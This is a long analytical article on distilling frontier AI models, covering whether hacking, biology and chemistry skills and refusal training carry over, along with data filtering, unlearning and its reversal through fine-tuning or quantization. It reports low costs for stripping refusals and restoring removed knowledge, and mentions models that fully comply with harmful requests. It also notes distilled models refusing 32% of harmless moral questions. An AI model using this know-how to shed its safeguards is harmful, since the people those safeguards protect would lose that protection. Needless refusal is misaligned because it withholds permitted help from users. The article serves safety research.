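Biology is a better check, because Claude refuses many questions there too. Fable 5 refused most of the requests in GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on the test, according to thezvi, which suggests that a teacher model's refusals don't keep a student model from learning a subject. Moonshot could have got its biology from published research or from another company's model, but it could have got material on hacking the same way.

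*ExploitBench* (2026), the paper that introduced the exploit test, found the same weakness in one of Anthropic's own models. Claude Haiku, a small model, could trigger the flaws but mostly failed to get any further. An earlier Kimi model got stuck at the same point, as did GLM and MiniMax models. Anthropic's filters don't limit what Anthropic can train its own models on, so something else must explain Haiku's weakness, most likely its size.

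The filters may also have failed to keep hacking material from at least one copier. Anthropic says that Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, distilled hacking-related skills from leading US models. GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 on both of the institutes' tests, so if Anthropic is right, either the material helped very little or Zhipu saved it for a later model.

### How much of the gap is ordinary delay?

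Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its general index, so Kimi K3's five-point gap was smaller than usual. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both older than Kimi K3, trailed by four to seven months in hacking. The delay was longer on simulated network attacks than on short tasks, though UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

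Estimates of Kimi K3's general delay range from three to six months. scaling01 calculated 4.4 to 5.3 months from an early, unofficial index score of 155.5, and the later score of 158 would shorten that. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests three to five months, and thezvi's median guess is six.

Kimi K3 was about as far behind on the network attack as it was in general. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, according to Basckeira in *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*. Kimi K3 averaged 17 five months later. So missing attack data can explain very little of its delay on this test.

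Kimi K3 looks much worse on the exploit test, mainly because of the models it is compared with. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected organisations, gained full control on 21 of the same 41 flaws. No other model did so on any of them in the standard set-up. Bugcrowd, a security company that helped build the test, reported that GPT-5.5 managed two, but Cheng and colleagues note that the only other model to succeed needed proprietary software around it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a good result for Mythos Preview, though the test's creators verified the scores and transcripts.

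Kimi K3's zero for full control therefore looks less odd. Nearly every US model that spring also scored zero, including GPT-5.5 in the standard set-up. Kimi K3 roughly matches GPT-5.5 in Artificial Analysis' general ranking.

The comparison was unusual because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates its lead at about seven months, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, based mostly on tests of exploit writing. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so it was at the level the trend would reach in November. A model released in July with an ordinary delay of five months would be at the trend's February level. The two would be nine months of normal progress apart, which is enough for a very large gap even if the later model had no special weakness in hacking.

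Moonshot's earlier record does not suggest a particular weakness in hacking either. When CAISI, the US institute, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model trailed the leading US models in both software engineering and hacking.

### Other reasons for a low score

Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking. It published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, and scaling01 points out that none covered hacking, while 24 covered vision or multi-step tasks. One practitioner quoted by thezvi says that GLM-5.2's developers left hacking out of its training data, so any hacking skill it has came from general ability. Kimi K3 could be similar. This explanation is easy to confuse with the filter explanation, because attack material is missing in both cases. But a company that never tried to teach its model hacking can decide to start. It may not need a teacher model, since a program can check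 whether an exploit works and reinforcement learning can use the result as its training signal.

Another practitioner in the same discussion, s1r1us, found Kimi K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of their own security tests. This puzzled them because such tests mostly measure reasoning about code, and a model that lost that ability should also get worse at programming. Their best guess was that Kimi K3 is bad at complex reasoning. But Kimi K3 scored about level with GPT-5.5 on a different private security test, so testers do not agree that it is especially weak at security.

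Results outside hacking fit the guess about reasoning. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Anthropic has no reason to filter out mathematics, so filtering can't explain a shortfall there. Kimi K3 may look closer to the frontier than it is because many general tests are too easy to separate the best models.

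*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security-testing company Irregular, gives the most useful detail on where the model fails. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of tasks. The model did well on self-contained technical problems, including some in browser exploitation. It was also the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model could do at the end of 2025. On the hardest set, open-ended research on real targets, it made progress but didn't complete any of the tasks. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 is held back less by gaps in basic security knowledge than by being too unreliable to keep a long operation on course. If filters had kept attack material out of its training, one would expect the reverse, a capable agent with gaps in its security knowledge.

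Weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't bring out everything the model could do, probably explains a little of the gap. UK AISI says its earlier tests slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune the set-up for them. The two institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. The model also seems to use a lot of tokens, which is a disadvantage under a fixed limit. But GPT-5.5 gained only two cases of full control from proprietary software. A better set-up might have gained Kimi K3 a few too, but it is very unlikely to have gained it twenty.

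The exploit result is also unlikely to be bad luck. A model with a true success rate of 7% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 41 tasks, so Kimi K3's true rate is probably lower than that. The leading US models succeeded about half the time. The network result is much less certain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. A bigger problem is that all 41 flaws are in one unusually well-defended piece of software, and the institutes' overall hacking estimate for Kimi K3 rests on that test alone. Kimi K3 might do relatively better against the neglected systems that many organisations run.

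### What would settle the question

The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of the same base model on one teacher's answers, one with the teacher's filters on and the other with them off, and then test both copies on hacking and ordinary programming. Anthropic could do this, since it has access to Claude without the filters. If both copies programmed equally well but only the one trained on unfiltered answers could write serious exploits, The Decoder's explanation would look right.

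An easier check would compare Kimi K3 with an older US model with the same general score, using the same software and limits for both. If Kimi K3 lags at hacking only because of ordinary delay, the two should do about equally well. If Kimi K3 did clearly worse, attack material is probably missing from its training, though only Moonshot's records could show whether a teacher model withheld it or Moonshot never looked for it. Evaluators could also give Kimi K3 a small amount of extra security training, since its parameters are public. A quick jump in its scores would suggest that most of the ability was already there, as seems to have been the case with Qwen, which became much better at competition maths after training on 1,000 worked solutions.

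Later results suggest that the dangerous capability arrives late rather than not at all, at least for open models as a group. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates. These results are not directly comparable with ExploitBench, because starting from a published Firefox fix is a different task. Still, an open model was writing working exploits for a major browser three months after Kimi K3 failed to gain full control on any of the 41 flaws.

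### Harmless answers and hazardous chemistry

More direct evidence from chemistry suggests that a developer could block all of a teacher model's dangerous answers and still pass on a good part of its dangerous ability. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on a stronger model's harmless chemistry answers and found that this closed about 40% of the gap between the two models on hazardous tasks.

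A figure like that is only as reliable as the grading behind it. A program can check whether an exploit works, but graders won't carry out hazardous chemistry to check an answer, and one wrong detail can make an expert-looking answer useless. An earlier method counted the expected technical keywords in an answer. To test it, Kaunismaa and colleagues had an AI model plant realistic errors in good answers and checked whether the scores fell. Keyword grading caught only 10.5% of the errors. Comparative grading, in which a strong AI model judges each part of an answer against reference answers, caught 50.9%.

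Human experts also judged which of two answers would work better. Comparative grading agreed with them 88% of the time. Keyword grading agreed 75% of the time, barely better than always picking the longer answer (72%). Keyword grading also rated published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemistry no higher than answers from a weak open model, because neither contained many of the expected words.

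A copy can therefore look better than it is. It may have learned a stronger model's vocabulary, much as the imitators of 2023 learned ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, and still make mistakes that would ruin the result. Comparative grading reduces the problem but still missed about half the planted errors. The 40% figure is good evidence that some of the ability transferred, but much weaker evidence of how often the copy's instructions would work.

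### When a dangerous skill can stay behind

A dangerous skill is easiest to separate from general ability when it depends on facts that appear in few places and that a model could not work out from the rest of its training. Skills in parts of biology and chemistry are more likely to depend on such facts than hacking is, although the chemistry result suggests that even there much of the skill is general.

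A dangerous skill is much harder to separate out when it is mostly an ordinary skill put to a harmful use. Writing an exploit takes a close understanding of code and the persistence to recover from failed attempts, and a company that wants a better programming model will train for both. Removing attacks from the training data therefore doesn't remove the skill, just as Hinton's small network learned to recognise most 3s without seeing any.

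A dangerous skill can arrive later than a model's other skills because it needs more of the same general ability. Finding software flaws seems to need less of that ability than exploiting them. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a startup, that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Until spring 2026, almost no model could use a flaw to gain full control of a system, even when its developers didn't have to get around a teacher model's filters. A copy made before the dangerous skill arrives can be good at programming but poor at serious hacking. That is a reason to expect less harm from it for a while, but its successor may gain the missing skill just by becoming better at programming.

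## Can the dangerous part be left out on purpose, and does it stay out?

Kimi K3 was poor at serious hacking in July 2026, though Moonshot probably didn't plan it that way. A developer can also try to leave out a dangerous skill on purpose. Data filtering removes material about the skill before training. Unlearning trains a model that already has the knowledge until it stops showing that knowledge. A developer can also combine unlearning with distillation by suppressing the knowledge in one model, then using that model to teach a new one whose parameters start as random numbers.

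Filtering the training data works well for keeping out specialised facts but much less well for hacking skills. Even where it works, someone with the right data can restore the knowledge through further training for under $100 of computing time, at least in the small models researchers have tested. Knowledge removed after training, through unlearning, comes back even more easily, sometimes by accident.

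### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3's successor, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. The model steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the version it meant to release, the company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

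Moonshot measured the effect on an unpublished in-house test. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's scores.

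| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is a guess. All four percentages are what a test of 21 tasks would produce, although 42 or 63 tasks would fit as well. With 21 tasks, filtering cost the model only two of them, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The rise from Kimi K3's 7 to the released model's 17 is much too large for that. (Kimi K3's 32% in the test by UK AISI and CAISI measured something else, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

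Further training raised the score by 57 points, and filtering lowered it by less than 10. At face value, about five-sixths of the improvement came from something other than the material Moonshot removed, most likely general practice at programming and long tasks. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a little generous given the security tasks in the reinforcement learning, but the released version was trained without those tasks and still solved most of the test.

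A filter might do better than this. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so Kimi K3 presumably kept whatever it had learned about attacks during pre-training. The filter may also have missed some material. And the test may have understated the filter's effect, because the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum, which left little room to show a difference. Filtering did double the share of tasks the model failed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit hacking at all, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

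Anyone has been able to download the released version since November, but as of early December there seem to be no published independent tests of its hacking ability. Such a test could check the 81% figure, but measuring how much the filtering achieved would also require testing the unfiltered version.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It doesn't present the released model as harmless. The company says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, filtering moved the model from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. The filter worked by that standard, but a second-best model can still solve four-fifths of a set of real exploit tasks.

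### Filtering from the start

Filtering has a better record with specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data, and for the others they removed documents related to biological weapons.

Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of terms common in papers on hazardous biology. For the main stage of training, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. For the last stage, they also tried using a small model to identify the harmless documents among those flagged, which let them keep nearly half. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

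The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the standard test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

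O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the parameters). Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this retraining substantially better throughout.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read the same experiment less favourably. They estimate that restoring the knowledge takes roughly 10,000 steps and that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues largely concede that computing power is not much of an obstacle, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can run several thousand. They expect the data to be the real obstacle. The team that made the test and the matching collection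 of about 24,000 documents spent over $200,000 on them, and that material is fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous text would take rarer expertise, though nobody knows how good the collection would have to be.

A filter that removes whole documents can miss some of the forbidden subject. GPT-2 was trained on English pages but still picked up basic French, apparently from short quotations in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and propose removing individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing words and phrases left their largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents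 were removed. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

Rathi and Radford also compared how much training it took to undo each safeguard in their largest model. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after word-level filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report a tenfold advantage for document filtering. The difference may be partly because they deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Results seem to depend on such details. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found one attempt at filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

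O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with tendencies such as producing abusive text, which need no precise knowledge and which filtering has not reliably prevented. Hacking needs some precise knowledge but also a lot of ordinary programming skill, so it fits neither description well.

### Biological models without viruses

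Developers of specialised biological models have relied on filtering training data more than on any other safeguard. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left out of the training data viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. One of them told Stanford University (2025) that this was to stop people using the model to create new or more dangerous diseases.

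The exclusion worked as intended on the model as released. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that Evo 2 became worse at modelling the DNA of human viruses and at making predictions about them. When testers prompted it for proteins from the excluded viruses, the developers described the results as "effectively random", as quoted by ScienceBlog.

Those tests do not show what happens after further training. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Black and colleagues, who trained Evo 2 on viruses its developers had excluded and improved some of the abilities the developers had tried to leave out. But nobody has a version of Evo 2 trained on everything to compare it with, so it's impossible to say how much of the lost ability came back.

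Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training both versions themselves. They followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns to fill in missing parts of proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some models on all the proteins and others on a set without viral ones.

The filter mainly weakened the models on viral proteins, and this effect grew with model size. In one test, which involved predicting how mutations change a protein, the largest unfiltered model did much better than the smallest on both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models improved just as much with size on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. Much of the loss was in the one family of viruses that the unfiltered models had learned best, so the average is a poor guide to the filter's effect on any particular virus.

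Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing time cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model and roughly $15 for one about a fifth of its size. The restored models became very slightly worse at non-viral proteins. These costs exclude collecting the data, but most of the relevant data is public. The researchers measured prediction, which falls far short of the ability to cause harm, and they did not release their models.

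These training runs cost only a few dozen dollars partly because the models are small. The cost of training on a given number of tokens is roughly proportional to a model's size, so O'Brien and colleagues' $50 run would cost about $5,000 on a similar model a hundred times larger. The number of tokens needed may also change with size. Maiwald and colleagues found that undoing the filter took a larger share of the original training in larger models, while Rathi and Radford found that it took a smaller share. Either way, the cost seems unlikely to stop a well-funded group.

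Controlling access to the data might work better than relying on how much it costs to restore the ability. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some families of viruses, the model got worse mainly at those families, and its knowledge of the others did not make up for the loss. Anyone who wanted the missing ability would need the missing data, which is hard to get if it is secret or was never collected, but easy to get if it is in a public database.

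### Knowledge that is only hidden

A model that has stopped showing an ability can give the same answers as one that never learned it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself rather than just training the model to refuse to share it, but it seems to have much the same weakness.

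Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a removed ability stays removed, using two small language models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model seemed to have forgotten Korean. But when both models were then trained on some Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. The same thing happened with models that seemed to have forgotten multiplication and division.

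Developers therefore can't tell whether unlearning has worked by testing the model's answers alone. They also have to try to reteach the knowledge and make a fair comparison with a model that never had it.

Hidden knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with ones protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Before any further training, both worked about equally well. After training on ordinary text unrelated to biology, the circuit-breaking models quickly recovered the knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could therefore undo circuit breaking without knowing it was there.

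Compression can have a similar effect, and it requires no training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that storing an unlearned model's parameters with fewer digits can bring back what the model had supposedly forgotten. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Unlearning usually changes each parameter only a little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose it moves one from 0.42 to 0.44. If the parameters are then rounded to one decimal place, both values become 0.4 and the change disappears. When that happens to most of the parameters, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed version of the original, with its knowledge intact.

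Compression is common and can bring back unlearned knowledge, so a smaller copy can be more dangerous than the model it came from. The 2024 study found that making larger changes during unlearning looked promising as a defence, though it could damage the model. *KUDA* (2026) describes a newer unlearning method and reports no consistent recovery of the knowledge after compression to 8 or 4 bits per parameter. That result covers only compression, so further training might still restore the knowledge. A filtered model doesn't have this problem with compression, because no earlier version of it contained the knowledge.

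### Teaching a fresh model

The hidden knowledge is in the old parameters, so one remedy is to discard them. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean or arithmetic with ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled each suppressed model into a new one with random parameters. The new models learned the abilities their teachers still displayed, but little of the suppressed skill. When the researchers tried to restore that skill, the new models relearned it much more slowly than the suppressed originals, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

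This protection is far more expensive than ordinary unlearning because the developer has to train a new model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried adding random noise to the suppressed model's parameters and repairing the damage with distillation. More noise gave more protection but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computing power needed to train one. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

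The method did less well on a more realistic problem. Lee and colleagues applied it to hazardous biology and hacking knowledge in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. It made the knowledge harder to restore, but general knowledge scores fell by nearly 5%, and some existing methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to a short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. That is plausible, but a longer repair stage has yet to be tested.

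In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment, by contrast, a student model gained hazardous ability from a teacher's harmless answers. The results probably differ for two reasons. Ordinary chemistry helps a great deal with hazardous chemistry, while English text contains almost nothing that helps with Korean. The chemistry student was also an existing open model that already had plenty of chemistry knowledge, whereas Lee and colleagues' models started with no knowledge at all.

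Most people who copy a frontier model start from a good existing model. Their copies keep whatever that starting model learned in pre-training, even if the developer carefully suppressed dangerous capabilities in the frontier model. Distilling into an untrained model can help a developer release a safer small version of its own model, but it gives the developer no control over what competitors build.

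### Can the user supply what is missing?

Removing a fact from a model may not help if its user can look the fact up and supply it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Without the summary, a model had to know the answer. With it, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even when the summary contained the answer, so there is a case for using both filtering and circuit breaking. But no combination the researchers tried withstood someone who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

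The objection is therefore correct about single facts. The researchers reply that if a search can find the information, a person could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is fair for the test questions, which they designed to be easy for a non-expert with the summary. It is less convincing for a long project, where a model might help by choosing among dozens of papers, finding contradictions between them and working out how to handle those contradictions. The experiment did not test that kind of help. Filtering probably does less to prevent it as models improve, because a better general model needs fewer specialised facts to understand what it reads.

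In hacking, the document is usually part of the task. Moonshot's test supplied the source code. Anyone can download the source code for much widely used software, so the user has little else to supply.

In biology, the effect of filtering depends more on the user. An expert who knows which papers matter can give them to a filtered model and lose little. A novice often doesn't know what is missing, and a filtered model is less likely to reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer hosting its own model can use this by filtering the model and connecting it to a library of the sensitive papers only for trusted users. But with an open-weight model, anyone can connect their own library.

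## Does the safety training come across?

Filtering and unlearning try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model, whereas refusal training leaves the ability in place. Anthropic claims that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and the Frontier Model Forum says much the same, but neither published refusal rates to support the claim.

Published tests give mixed results. Distilled models often refuse less than their teachers, but most still refuse a good deal, and some give fewer harmful answers than comparable undistilled models. But refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight copy. Distilled models can also pick up good or bad habits that never appear in their teachers' answers.

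### Why a student might not learn to refuse

The simplest way for a student to learn refusals is from examples, but its training data may contain hardly any. A company copying a model's programming skill mostly asks about programming, so the teacher has little to refuse. If the teacher does refuse, the company will probably discard the answer as useless.

A developer that copies a model can choose to collect its safe answers too. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about topics like dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics. So a copy may avoid the topics its developer worries about but lack safeguards on weapons.

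DeepSeek's distilled models had few obvious chances to learn to refuse harmful requests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that DeepSeek gave R1 a separate stage of safety training, using a reward model built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documents no such stage for the smaller models it trained on 800,000 samples from R1. Their refusals must have come from those samples or from the models DeepSeek started with.

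A student model that already refuses harmful requests can also lose some of that behaviour during distillation, even if the new data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used ordinary instructions to distil larger models into three small models that had refusal training. On one standard set of harmful requests, the Llama student's compliance rose from 12% to 40% and the Qwen student's from 18% to 31%. On another set, the Gemma student's compliance rose from 16% to 51%.

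Those losses occurred when the training examples were in the chat format that the models use with customers. When the examples were plain text, the Qwen and Gemma students lost very little, while the Llama student still rose to 30%. The teacher may not have caused most of the losses. When the researchers trained the students on the same chat-format data without a teacher, Gemma reached 53% and Qwen 32%, about the same as with a teacher. Only Llama did clearly worse with a teacher.

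Harmless data doesn't always do this much damage. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on harmless answers from unmodified versions of themselves. Unsafe responses rose only from 1% to 2% in one and from 4% to 6% in the other. Each model was learning to imitate one it already matched, so training probably changed it very little.

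A student never inherits its teacher's system-level safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, about 10% of R1's responses were unsafe with the company's external risk controls on, and more than 20% were unsafe without them. Even a perfect copy of R1's parameters would start with the higher rate.

### R1's students, their teacher and their base models

A student's low refusal rate doesn't show that distillation caused it, since the teacher or the base model may have refused just as rarely. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1, the largest of its students, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek built that student on. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely.

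| Test | Llama 3.3 (base) | R1's student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student did worse than Llama on every test, so distillation seems to have made it somewhat less cautious. It wasn't consistently worse than R1, and it was three times as likely as R1 to respond safely to a request for help with a cyberattack. But all three were weak on safety. OpenAI's o3-mini, tested alongside them, responded safely to 81% of the cyberattack requests.

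The student had become somewhat more willing to help with harm, and its unsafe answers were also somewhat more useful than Llama's. Zhou and colleagues took policy-breaking questions that both models had answered unsafely, and two automatic graders scored the student's answers as more helpful.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found much less damage. It tested all six models distilled from R1 on Chinese-language questions that a model should decline because they invite discrimination or conflict with the test's list of acceptable values. It compared their answers with those of instruction-tuned models of the same size and family.

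| Student | Refusals: comparison model | Refusals: student | Harmful answers: comparison model | Harmful answers: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

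Each student's refusal rate was within five points of its comparison model's, and four of the six students gave fewer harmful answers than their comparison models. R1 refused 67.6% of the questions on the same benchmark and gave no harmful answers, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). All six students did worse than R1, their teacher, with refusal rates 5 to 13 points lower.

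Some of the comparison models were not the ones DeepSeek started from. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built the 14B and 32B students on Qwen models without instruction tuning, the stage in which developers usually add refusals. Yet the 32B student refused almost as often as its instruction-tuned counterpart. It may have learned to refuse from R1's samples or from refusals in its pre-training web text.

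Some evidence supports the first explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the opening sentence of a student's reasoning could determine whether it went on to refuse. The same openings had broadly similar effects in two of R1's students, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The most likely reason is that both learned from R1, though the researchers offer this only as one possible explanation.

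The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did start from a model with refusal training, so it had more refusal behavior to lose. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* also tested models against an attack designed to get past their refusals. Distillation raised the attack's success rate on the Llama model from 7.9% to 58.6%, but it made little difference to two of the Qwen models and made two others more resistant.

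Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the 32B student fully refused only 26.5% of unsafe prompts from a widely used English test, less than half its rate on the Chinese questions. The gap may exist because DeepSeek collected more refusals on the subjects in the Chinese test, but the two tests also count refusals differently.

The worst result comes from medicine, where Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a student on a medical model's harmless answers in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. The student responded unsafely to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the base model.

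### Kimi K2.5 and other recent models

Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, is a better test of the claim about commercial copies. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, although nobody outside the company knows how much of K2.5 came from that. In an independent safety evaluation, Yong and colleagues (2026) found that K2.5 had similar dual-use abilities (skills that serve both legitimate and harmful work) to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but refused significantly fewer questions related to weapons. With under $500 of further training, the evaluators cut its refusals on a standard test from 100% to 5%.

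The 100% result counts against the claim that copies lack safeguards. K2.5 clearly had refusal training from somewhere. That training worked on the openly harmful requests found in standard tests, but less well on weapons questions, where it mattered more.

A comparison of 27 models also shows no simple divide between copies and originals. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reports the pilot of a benchmark that asks models for help with terrorism. The models ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude and an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, Falcon3. MiniMax came close behind, although Anthropic accuses its developer of distilling Claude too. The developer may have added its own refusal training, or the model may have picked up some of Claude's caution. Either way, it is hard to call the model a copy without safeguards. The pilot graded only one response per prompt, so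 it doesn't show how the models would respond to a persistent user.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones, and its results suggest that the distilled models are safer in some ways and less safe in others. In one privacy test, the distilled models leaked information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the others. But they agreed with stereotypes about twice as often and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5%. A higher refusal rate can mean that a model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

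### What it costs to remove refusals

Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight copy. Hadley's pilot included two publicly available models whose refusal training other people had deliberately removed. The models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

This would matter less if removing refusals also ruined a model's abilities. CTC Sentinel says that removal can make a model perform worse, especially at frontier scale, but gives no figure for the loss. In the smaller models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, the damage to ordinary answers ranged from almost nothing to 30 points, depending on the method.

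Reasoning models seem to lose more ability than ordinary chat models when their refusals are removed. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this to four of them with a method that does little harm to chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, and the models still refused more often than chat models do after the same treatment. In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse can form gradually over many sentences, which may make it harder to separate from the rest of the model's thinking.

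Even a 30% loss of reasoning ability reduces effective dangerous capability far less than the gain in compliance increases it. But a model with that loss may be much less useful for long tasks.

Nobody has published comparable figures for the largest open models. Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer tried to remove the model's refusals before release and reported the results. He estimates that a competent team could do the work in a few weeks.

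### Habits that pass through unrelated data

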